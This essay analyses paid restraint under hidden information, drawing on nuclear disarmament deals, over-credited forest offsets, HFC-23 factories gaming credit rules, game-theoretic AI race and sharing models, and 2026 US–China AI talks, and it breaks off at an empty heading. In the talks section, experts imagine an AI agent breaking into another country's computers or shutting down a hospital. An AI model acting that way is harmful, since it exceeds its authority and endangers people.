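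In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement, which set out an exchange in stages. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised at least $175 million to help with dismantling. In December, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but the memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine.

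The last warheads left Ukraine for Russia by June 1996. The other parties could see that Ukraine had given up its weapons, but Russia broke the promises it had made in return when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. In Powell's terms this was a commitment problem, and better information about the warheads in 1994 would not have solved it.

### Libya, 2003

Libya was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but had told inspectors nothing about its weapons work. It had bought centrifuge parts, uranium and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It had also ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges but had assembled very few. It also held roughly 25 tonnes of mustard gas.

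Libyan officials began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq was starting. In October, Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American officials said the nuclear work had gone further than they had believed, while the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, considered it at an early stage. Both could be right, because Libya had bought a great deal of equipment but could not yet do much with it.

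Libya wanted to end its isolation. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of states that sponsor terrorism. It is hard to say how much of this was in return for giving up the weapons programmes, because Libya was also settling claims over the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie.

In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to invade. Libya had handed over much more than North Korea did, but its new government then reported chemical weapons that Gaddafi had never declared.

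### Whether a half-built programme is worth the most

The political scientist Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) is about states that use the threat of building a nuclear bomb to win concessions. *Latency* is the technical capacity to build one. Volpe argues that a state closer to a bomb often gets less. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, a state needs enough capacity to make the threat believable, but not so much that others doubt its promise to stop. Volpe places this range around the ability to produce *fissile material*, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb.

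A calculation shows how the two requirements work against each other. Suppose preventing a state's bomb with certainty is worth 120 to a payer. A deal is then worth 120 times the chance that the state would build the bomb without a deal, times the chance that it would keep its promise to stop.

| State of the programme | Chance of a bomb without a deal | Chance that the state keeps a deal | Value of a deal to the payer |
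|---|---|---|---|
| Barely started | 10% | 90% | 11 |
| Half-built | 60% | 70% | 50 |
| Nearly finished | 95% | 20% | 23 |

The half-built programme brings the best price only because trust falls steeply in the last row. A state that has nearly finished can do the rest quickly and perhaps in secret, and because it has invested so much, others will suspect that it is only buying time. If inspectors could keep trust at 70 per cent, a deal over the nearly finished programme would be worth 80, and more capability would always mean more leverage. Volpe's argument therefore depends on how hard it is to check that a state has stopped.

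In 1994, North Korea was in the range Volpe describes. It could separate plutonium but had not tested a weapon, and it was promised two reactors that would have cost over $4 billion in return for restraint. But this is weak confirmation, because North Korea is one of the cases from which Volpe developed the argument. The publisher's description on Schweitzer Online lists the others as Japan, West Germany and Iran.

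Ukraine is harder to place because it had finished warheads but could not make fissile material, which should have made its threat weak. Its promise to disarm turned out to be easy to believe despite the warheads, because it could send them away by train and could not make new ones. This suggests that a state's distance from a bomb matters less than whether it can reverse its concession. North Korea could easily reverse its freeze because its reactor stayed in place.

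Libya had too little capability to make a convincing threat, so Volpe's argument implies that it should have gained little. It received no reactors or cash for its programme, which fits. The United States did lift sanctions that Libya badly wanted removed, but it had imposed many of them over terrorism, so their removal does not show how much Libya gained by giving up its centrifuges. These cases support the half of Volpe's argument about trust more than the half about capability. None of them shows a threat failing because a state's programme was too small. Such a state would probably never have received an offer, so it would not appear among famous bargains.

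### Forests that were never going to fall

REDD+ is an international scheme for reducing deforestation, and many of its projects raise money by selling carbon credits. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. Early projects forecast how much forest they would lose without protection and earned credits when they lost less. They usually based the forecast on past losses in a reference area they had chosen. Environmental scientist Thales West told Eos (*REDD+ Results and Realities*, 2025) that the more "catastrophic" the forecast, the more credits a project can claim, which gives developers an incentive to exaggerate.

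*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) compared these forecasts with what happened in similar forests that had no project. For each project, the study combined several of these forests into a *synthetic control*, weighted to have lost forest at about the same rate as the project area before the project began. The control's losses after that date are an estimate of what the project area would have lost without the project.

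Suppose a project area and its control area each lost 100 hectares of forest a year before the project began. Once it begins, the control area loses 120 hectares a year and the project area loses 110, so the project has saved about 10 hectares a year. If its developers had forecast a loss of 400 hectares a year without the project, they would claim to have saved 290.

West and colleagues studied 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. After they dropped sites without a good match, 26 projects remained, and only six showed evidence of reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had published enough data to compare credits, and their forecasts implied 89 million credits by 2020. According to the forest research centre CIFOR, the published study estimated that 5.4 million of these, or 6.1 per cent, were backed by real emissions reductions. Companies and individuals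 had already used at least 14.6 million of the projects' credits to offset their own emissions.

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called on *Science* to retract or heavily revise the study. Several of them work for a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group at Verra, which certified the projects, but their objections are specific enough to judge on their merits.

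Some objections concern the choice of controls. One Congolese project protected dense rainforest from a logging company with rights to it. Three of its four control areas were mostly savanna, and none had any land under a logging concession. Others concern the arithmetic. West and colleagues divided the real savings by the number of credits that projects first expected to issue, not the smaller number they issued, and made an error in converting hectares to carbon. Correcting both raises the share from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent.

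Their objection to the satellite data could matter much more. If a map detects a fraction R₁ of real clearing and wrongly marks a fraction R₂ of standing forest as cleared, the measured difference in clearing between two areas is the true difference multiplied by (R₁ − R₂). In wet tropical forest the two rates are about 0.83 and 0.002, so the map shows 83 per cent of the forest a project saved. For drier parts of Africa, Mitchard and colleagues take rates of 0.19 and 0.08 from another study, so the map would show only 11 per cent.

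Later studies covered more projects. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects and found support for 13.2 per cent of the credits. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects.

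| Estimate | Projects | Share of the claimed benefit that was real |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 18 | 6.1% |
| The same, with corrections by Mitchard and colleagues | 18 | 9.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | 52 | 13.2% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | about 9% |

These estimates are not independent, because Swinfield and colleagues include results from both earlier studies and West is one of their co-authors. The estimates also measure slightly different things, with some counting credits and others hectares. Still, even the estimate most favorable to the projects implies that they claimed more than seven times what they achieved.

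Swinfield and colleagues also tested the claim that global satellite maps miss clearing that the projects' own maps detect. Inside the project areas, a European Union map showed a median loss of 0.26 per cent of the forest a year, while the projects had reported 0.17 per cent. This weakens the general claim but does not fully answer Mitchard and colleagues, whose error rates apply to the different map that West and colleagues used.

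In the combined study, 36 of the 44 projects slowed deforestation, and three saved more than they had claimed. Where claims were too high, it was mainly because the projects had overstated the danger to the forest. Seventeen projects had published maps of their reference areas, which were generally easier to reach and less densely forested than the protected land, and so more likely to be cleared. In one Peruvian case, the average journey to the reference area took 14 hours, against 26 for the project's own forest. The reference areas lost 0.69 per cent of their forest a year during the projects, while better-matched controls lost 0.41 per cent.

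West and colleagues suggest three explanations for the high forecasts, which could all be true: poor forecasting, rules that fixed a forecast for ten years even if conditions changed, and deliberate inflation by developers to sell more credits. Honest mistakes should have produced some forecasts that were too low, but nearly all were too high.

Even so, a one-sided error can arise without anyone lying. Suppose two owners would each clear 10 hectares a year, and an official formula predicts 5 for one and 15 for the other. The formula is right on average, but the owner with the prediction of 15 can earn credits for 5 hectares by changing nothing, while the other would have to clear 5 hectares less before earning any. Only the owner with the high prediction is likely to join. Economists call this *adverse selection*, meaning that an offer attracts the parties for whom it is too generous. To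 avoid it, a payer needs to know something about the owners who stay out, as well as check the honesty of those who join.

The exaggeration was also costly for honest sellers. According to Swinfield and colleagues, the controversy contributed to a fall of more than $1.1 billion in the value of the voluntary carbon market in 2023. Buyers who cannot tell sound credits from worthless ones will pay less for both.

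### A waste gas worth more than the product

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, let factories in developing countries earn credits for burning the gas instead of releasing it. Each tonne destroyed earned about 11,700 credits. Destroying the gas cost less than 50 cents a credit, according to a 2005 paper from the UN climate secretariat, and credits could sell for $10 or more.

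A factory making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year would produce 150 tonnes of HFC-23 if waste ran at 1.5 per cent of output, and 300 tonnes at 3 per cent. The higher rate would earn it an extra 1.76 million credits, worth $17.6 million at $10 each, and add less than $900,000 to its disposal costs.

The scheme's designers had foreseen the temptation and set two limits, which the CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001* (2010) describes. A factory could earn credits on no more refrigerant than it had made in its best year between 2000 and 2004. It could also claim a waste rate no higher than its lowest annual rate in that period, and never above 3 per cent. These limits capped factories' claims, but a factory that cut its waste rate below its limit would lose money.

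Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for destroying it. Carbon Market Watch's formal request to change the rules, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), gives plant-level figures from the monitoring reports of 17 projects. Before the scheme, waste rates had varied widely from year to year. Under the scheme, eleven plants ran at or just above the highest rate that earned credits, which strongly suggests that plants were aiming for it.

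The most convincing evidence comes from two plants, one in China and one in Mexico, that used up their annual allowance early. They could earn no more credits that year, and both ran with much less waste. The Chinese plant's waste rate fell to 1.1 per cent, although it had never gone below 1.64 per cent before the scheme. The UN panel noted that the plant was making a normal amount of refrigerant at the time. When credits became available again, the waste rate went back up. Because each plant is compared with itself, differences between factories can't explain the result.

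Plants also adjusted their output to the crediting rules. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit for the year, then cut back or closed, and resumed on the first day of the next crediting year. The UN panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached their limits.

The scheme may not have raised emissions overall, despite the inflated claims. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, examined 12 projects and concluded that credits for false savings were nearly balanced by real savings that earned no credits. For example, plants destroyed all their waste gas, including gas above their limits. This is compatible with Schneider's finding, because cautious rules can protect a payer on average even while sellers exploit those rules.

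The outcome was worse under a related scheme in Russia, which had different rules. According to *Scientific American*, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that waste gas production at two plants rose sharply after crediting began in 2008, to levels the plants had never recorded before.

### When the payer knows and pays anyway

Hidden information may be only part of the problem. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Calel (2011) models a game in which the board that issues credits knows exactly what a developer would do without them, and still issues them for savings that are not real.

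Suppose a developer's best existing business earns 10 and emits 10 tonnes. He could instead build a plant that would earn 5 and emit 100 tonnes, or 20 tonnes with a filter. Credits for the 80 tonnes that the filter removes would raise his profit to 15, after the cost of the filter. The board would prefer that he never built the plant, but once he has, it must choose between 20 tonnes with credits and 100 tonnes without them, so it issues the credits. The developer expects this and builds. Emissions end up at 20 tonnes, twice what they would have been if nobody had offered to pay.

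The board could announce in advance that it will not pay for such plants, but the developer would not believe it. The payer has a commitment problem, and Calel finds that repeating the game does not remove it.

The result depends on the assumption that the board loses nothing by issuing credits. In practice, a buyer can use 80 credits to emit 80 tonnes somewhere else, which brings the total back to 100. A board that counted those tonnes would gain nothing by giving in. A payer spending its own money would also find it easier to refuse. The game fits the refrigerant factories only in part, because the scheme accepted only plants that had been running for years. Owners could not build a new plant to earn credits, but they could keep an old one open for that purpose.

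The board eventually tightened its rules. According to a campaigners' press release on PR Newswire, the board cut the credits for HFC-23 by two-thirds. The change applied only to new crediting periods, so most factories kept earning credits under the old terms until their current periods ended.

### Overstating, inflating and hiding

The forest developers overstated a plan by telling buyers that a forest was in more danger than it was, and they did not have to cut down any trees to make the claim. The refrigerant factories actually produced more waste, or avoided reducing it, so that somebody would pay them to destroy it. North Korea and Libya hid some of what they had, and could keep it while collecting the reward for giving up the rest.

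These forms of deception need different defences. A payer can guard against an overstated plan by comparing the seller with similar parties that nobody is paying. It can guard against inflation by basing the payment on a period before anyone knew that payment was possible, as the HFC-23 rules partly did. Neither precaution would have helped the United States find North Korea's uranium programme, because that required intelligence or much wider inspections.

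The evidence is strongest for inflation. The data come from the factories' own monitoring reports, nearly every eligible factory had joined the scheme, and two of them changed their behaviour when the reward disappeared. For overstated plans, there is strong evidence that forecasts were far too high, but weaker evidence that developers knew it. None of the three nuclear bargains is a clear case of a state expanding its programme in order to bargain it away. North Korea may have done this when it unloaded fuel from its reactor in 1994, which raised the stakes during a dispute, but the plutonium in that fuel was also useful for making bombs.

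Two of the three states hid something important, but nobody can say how often such concealment happens. Even if the three were a random sample, the result would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent. They are not a random sample, because they are well known for having signed deals and because the deals later collapsed or the governments fell. Gaddafi's undeclared chemical weapons came to light only after he was overthrown, and a state that hid a programme successfully would be on record as having kept its word.

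The carbon studies cover many more cases, but their rates of exaggeration may not carry over to bargains between states. A company that buys credits to meet a target can use a false one as easily as a real one, so it has little reason to question the baseline. A government paying to remove a threat to itself has a strong reason to check. But checking would also be harder, because researchers could test a forest project against dozens of similar forests, and a government has no comparable cases for judging what one particular state would have built.

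## The first models of AI races, 2016 to 2024

No comparable record of bargains exists for frontier AI, so researchers have relied on models. They used the earliest ones to study how carefully rivals would build a dangerous technology if each wanted to finish first, and whether it would help if the rivals knew more about each other. Only later models include bargaining, in the form of a deal in which one side holds back.

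### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the first well-known model. It began as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI, which is so powerful that finishing second counts for little. Each team's capability, between 0 and a maximum μ, measures how fast it could go without precautions. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.

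The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams, so losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1 and as good as winning safely when e is 0.

The model has three information conditions, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

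If the teams know nothing, both take full precautions and each wins half the time. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win almost 55 per cent of the time, but a tenth of those wins would end in disaster. Its chance of winning safely would fall to 49 per cent, so neither team cuts, and the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows its own capability, a weak team can no longer count on an even chance of winning. A team with a capability of 0.4 that took full precautions would lose to every possible rival. In equilibrium each team sets its safety at half its capability, so this team chooses 0.2 and beats only the one in five rivals that are weaker. The stronger team always wins, with an average capability of 4/3 and an average safety of 2/3, so the risk of disaster is one in three.

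If the teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader is at 1.5 and its rival at 1.3. The rival gets nothing if it loses, so it would cut its safety almost to zero for a chance to win, which would bring its score close to 1.3. The leader can stay ahead only by setting its safety at 0.2, the size of its lead, and the race then ends in disaster four times in five. A leader ahead by 1 or more can take full precautions, but three races in four are closer than that. The average risk of disaster is 42 per cent.

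For n teams, the safety level that results is the smaller of 1 and

- μ/(ne) if nobody knows any capability;
- c/(1 + e(n − 1)) if each team knows only its own capability, c;
- Δ/e for the leader if everyone knows all capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ.

The table applies these formulas to two teams.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if both know both |
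|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

*Racing to the precipice* is best known for concluding that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. In all three rows, teams that know nothing are the safest. But real developers know a good deal about their own laboratories, so it is more practical to compare the last two columns, either of which can be safer. When enmity is low, a leader that can see its lead has less reason to cut corners than one that has to guess.

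Additional teams and greater enmity can also raise the danger, especially if the winner depends more on risk-taking than on skill. With a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 1, a third team raises the risk from zero to one in three, even when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the model a pledge by developers to give away much of any enormous profit. The pledge should work much as lower enmity does in the table, because it makes coming second less bad for a developer.

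This result contrasts with Fearon's war model, in which two states could find a settlement if they shared everything they knew. The racing teams cannot agree to slow down or pay each other to stop, so each can only use what it learns to compete.

### When disclosure lowers the risk

In the 2016 model, a team with even the slightest advantage is certain to win the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption. Its players are states deploying a powerful military technology, and a disaster would harm all of them. Each state again trades safety against performance under the same three information conditions, but a lead in performance now raises its chance of winning by an amount that can vary. A race is more *decisive* if a small lead raises that chance more.

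In a common formula for contests, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its performance raised to a power r, which measures how decisive the contest is. If one side performs 10 per cent better than the other, it wins 52 per cent of the time when r is 1, 72 per cent when r is 10 and 99 per cent when r is 50.

Decisiveness affects how states react to learning a rival's strength. Suppose a state can improve its performance by 10 per cent by skipping some tests. If r is 2, this adds about 3 percentage points to its chance of beating a rival half as strong and about 5 points against an equal. If r is 10, it adds almost nothing against the weaker rival and 22 points against the equal. Learning that the rival is an equal therefore increases the temptation to skip tests only slightly when r is 2, but greatly when r is 10.

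Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that disclosing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In their model, the risk is lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except in highly decisive races. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous.

In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that public knowledge stops a state from entering a dangerous race to catch up because it wrongly believes it is behind. The United States made this kind of mistake in the late 1950s, when many of its politicians believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it actually had.

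The two models conflict less than their main results suggest. The 2016 model describes the most decisive race possible, which is where Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect disclosure to do harm. Its most striking comparison also involves teams that do not know their own capability, and no government deciding whether to publish its test results is in that position. Neither model can show how decisive a race for frontier AI would be, because that depends on the technology.

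Both models assume that rivals respond to their relative position as a calculating player would. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with people, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. After that, each further round had a one in five chance of being the last. The experiment was designed to separate the effects of the level of risk, participants' attitudes to risk, and their position in the race. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices, which supports the models' account of trailing competitors. However, individuals in an experiment do not face the ministries, engineers and voters who might restrain a state.

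A laggard does not always cut corners. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

### Why a leader may be unable to pay in cash

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, allow the rivals to make a deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs and helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. The model is dynamic, meaning each side can respond over time to what the other has done. No outside party enforces the deal, so each side has to find it worth keeping at every point.

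This is a form of paid restraint in which the payer is also a competitor. If the leader pays in money, its promise to keep paying can lose credibility as its lead grows.

Suppose the laggard's prospects in a race depend on how many steps behind it is. Racing has some value even for a distant laggard, because it produces useful technology along the way. The race is also bad for the leader, since the laggard might win or cause an accident that harms both.

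| Steps behind | What racing is worth to the laggard | What a race would cost the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 35 | 55 |
| 4 | 25 | 35 |
| 5 or more | 18 | 15 |

The leader advances one step a year while the laggard stays out. At five steps, no payment is acceptable to both, because the laggard wants at least 18 and the leader will pay at most 15.

In the year before that, when the laggard is four steps behind, a payment still looks possible. Waiting a year would reduce the value of racing from 25 to 18 for the laggard, so it would need at least 7 to wait. The delay would save the leader 20, so a payment of 15 would leave both better off, but there is no good time to make it.

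- If the leader pays at the start of the year, the laggard can take the 15 and race immediately, while it is only four steps behind.
- If the leader promises to pay at the end of the year, it will by then be five steps ahead. The laggard will race from that point whether it receives the money or not, so the leader keeps it.

The laggard therefore races at four steps. Both sides can work this out in advance, so at three steps they know the arrangement will end the following year, and the same reasoning applies. It applies again at two steps, so the deal fails in the first year.

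A lump sum does not help, because the laggard can take the money and still race. At two steps, a single payment of 60 for permanent restraint would be more than the 50 that racing is worth to the laggard and less than the 75 that the leader would lose in a race. But racing is still worth 50 to the laggard after it has been paid, and no court can make it return the money.

The argument depends on both sides being able to tell which payment will be the last. If progress is too slow or irregular for that, the prospect of further payments may keep the laggard out of the race. Cash can therefore work in some races, and Stafford and Trager claim only that sharing technology can succeed in cases where the leader cannot credibly promise to pay.

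### What sharing technology changes

Suppose that whenever the leader moves a step ahead, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so that the gap stays the same. Over the expected life of the arrangement, the leader loses advantage worth 30 to it, and the laggard gains 60. Suppose also that the race has the same chance of ending each year, so that these figures are the same every year.

When the laggard is two steps behind, the leader could withhold a discovery, but the gap would then widen to three and the laggard would start racing. The leader would lose 55 in a race and only 30 by sharing, so it shares. The laggard stays out because it prefers technology worth 60 to a race worth 50. The situation is the same the next year because the laggard is as close as it was before. Sharing technology therefore preserves the laggard's ability to punish a leader that stops sharing, whereas money would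 do so only if the laggard spent it on catching up.

The size of the gap determines whether the bargain holds. A laggard one step behind would choose to race, because racing is worth 70 to it and the technology on offer only 60. When the laggard is four steps behind, the leader can withhold a discovery, widen the gap to five and lose only 15 from the race that follows, so the laggard can't trust its promise to share. In this example the bargain holds only when the gap is two or three steps. Stafford and Trager also find that, when the rewards of technological leadership are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

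This resembles Volpe's claim about half-built nuclear programmes, except that the promise in doubt is the leader's promise to keep sharing, not the laggard's promise to stop. (If racing produced nothing useful along the way, a distant laggard would give up by itself and the leader would have nothing to buy.)

The pact can also hold without perfect monitoring, because the laggard may not gain from continuing its research in secret while collecting the leader's discoveries. Suppose a hidden programme costs 12 and adds a one in twenty chance of winning a prize worth 150. The expected gain is 7.5, less than the cost, so the laggard would not cheat even if nobody could catch it. If the programme were cheap enough or likely enough to succeed, the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, would not share its discoveries.

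The laggard has the opposite worry, that the leader is hiding new discoveries to avoid sharing them. The two sides could agree on a timetable of transfers, so that the laggard needs to check only whether each transfer has arrived and is useful. A timetable is less reliable than sharing after every discovery, because an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share when a transfer is due, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is withholding discoveries.

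### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the best-known exchange of technology for restraint. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which summarises a study by Klein and Patrick, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that accepted IAEA safeguards.

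The treaty fits the logic of the pact in one important respect. A country that runs reactors and trains nuclear engineers keeps some ability to start a weapons programme, so its suppliers have a continuing reason to treat it well. It also has more to lose if they stop supplying it. The treaty fits less closely in other respects, because the nuclear powers already had the weapons when they signed and so were not racing the recipients to build them. Many recipients also had other reasons for restraint, including protection by a nuclear-armed ally.

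Sharing can also make the forbidden technology easier to build. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to begin weapons programmes, although treaty members were less likely to begin them. The effect of the bargain is hard to separate from the kind of country that accepts it, since a government with no interest in weapons loses little by signing.

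AI may make this problem worse, because methods that improve a harmless system often improve a dangerous one too. A leader would have to find discoveries that are valuable to the laggard but do little to close the gap in the forbidden area. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model a related difficulty. In their model, two countries spend on arms, and the technology leader must consider how transferring dual-use technology would affect the laggard's economy and military strength.

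### Disclosure that depends on a commitment

Stafford and Trager's pact is a response to the commitment problem. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) addresses private information directly. Its players are computer agents that can read each other's programs.

The idea comes from earlier work on *commitment games*, in which players first make commitments and then act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided commitment leads to cooperation in this game, because if one player promises to cooperate, the other still does better by betraying them. Conditional commitments can lead to cooperation, because if each player submits a program that cooperates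 only when the other's program is committed to doing the same, neither gains by submitting a different one.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let the programs make disclosure conditional too. The earlier example of two states, each equally likely to be strong or weak, shows why this matters. A strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and fighting leaves each side worse off by 0.1 of the prize. A weak side could expect only 0.1 of the prize from fighting a strong one, so a strong opponent that knew of its weakness could demand almost 0.9.

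Suppose each side submits a program that reveals its side's strength and divides the prize according to the true odds if the other program is committed to doing the same. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and fights. Two equal sides then split the prize evenly, and a strong side takes 0.8 of it from a weak one. Before learning its opponent's strength, a strong side expects 0.65, compared with 0.55 from fighting, and a weak side expects 0.35, compared with 0.25. The weak side is willing to reveal its weakness because its opponent has already committed not to exploit it.

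The same device would help a state whose strength depends on a secret, as Japan's did in 1904. If Russia could have committed in advance to using Japan's war plan only to set the terms of a settlement, Japan could have revealed the plan.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem*, a type of result that identifies the outcomes players can sustain when they can respond to each other's behaviour. Their theorem gives conditions under which the agents, without a mediator, reach an outcome that nobody could improve on even after learning everyone's private information. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that some worthwhile sales must fail, because their buyer and seller can only make claims about their values, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton's agents can disclose information that the other side can rely on.

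Programs that consult each other can get stuck in a loop, because the first may need to know what the second will do, which depends on what the first will do. An established solution is for each program, in a small fraction of cases, to act without consulting the other. DiGiovanni and Clifton's own implementation is an approximate equilibrium, in which a player could gain at most a very small amount by switching to another program.

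The device needs strong enforcement. Each side has to see the other's commitment before disclosing anything, know that the disclosed information is true, and be sure that the program will run as written. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical even for software agents, and that their commitments may be incompatible. Governments are in a much worse position, because a minister cannot publish the procedure by which a cabinet will decide, and nobody can stop a later cabinet from changing it. A government also cannot unlearn what it has seen, so the reliability of Russia's promise not to use the plan would have depended entirely on the institution that punished it for doing so.

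Inspectors or monitoring software could make a narrow disclosure safer. For example, a device might report only whether a data centre's computing power exceeds an agreed limit, so that the other side learns little beyond what it needs for the bargain. But this would not bind either government to the terms that should follow from the disclosure.

### The seller the models leave out

The race models of 2016 and 2023 include private information, but no player chooses whether to reveal it. Capabilities are either hidden or known from the start, so players cannot exaggerate, bluff or send costly signals. They also cannot sell restraint. The models can therefore indicate when a payer should worry about publishing what it learns about a rival, but not what price the rival would ask or whether the rival would tell the truth.

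Stafford and Trager's pact has a buyer (the leader) and a seller (the laggard), but its main uncertainty is about what each side does after they agree. If the leader cannot observe capability, it also doesn't know how far behind the laggard is when they negotiate. In the numerical example, a laggard five steps behind would gain 18 by racing, and the leader would share nothing with it. If that laggard can pass for one three steps behind, it may receive discoveries worth much more than 18, which would also move it closer to the position it claimed. The leader could refuse to share without proof, but it would then lose worthwhile deals with laggards that really are three steps behind and cannot prove it.

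DiGiovanni and Clifton's device would solve this if a state could disclose its capability in a form that others could trust. That is easiest when the system already exists and outsiders can test it. But a payer for restraint needs to know about a system that the state has not built and, if the deal succeeds, never will. The state may have plans, engineers and computing power to show, but its chance of success is partly a forecast, and the state itself may not know it. None of the four models includes a state in this position selling restraint to a payer that must choose an offer without knowing the state's type.

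## What the theory predicts for paid restraint in frontier AI

The United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026. News reports of what they agreed mention warnings, testing and human control of military decisions, but don't mention paying China or anyone else to forgo frontier AI. A private offer, or an offer to a smaller country, could have gone unreported.

### The US–China talks

The Los Angeles Times reports that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, American officials hoped to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the subject as almost theoretical and turned to US controls on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". That November, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear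 weapons.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. When Donald Trump visited China in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in September as part of wider trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

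Xi then made a state visit to Washington, during which Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The agreement that followed was modest. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Experts told VOA that the channel might cover an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. They did not expect the talks to address comprehensive AI governance.

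The November meeting, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, added two announcements. Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

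The most concrete American measure that month was the opposite of a payment. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

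### One offer to a state of unknown type

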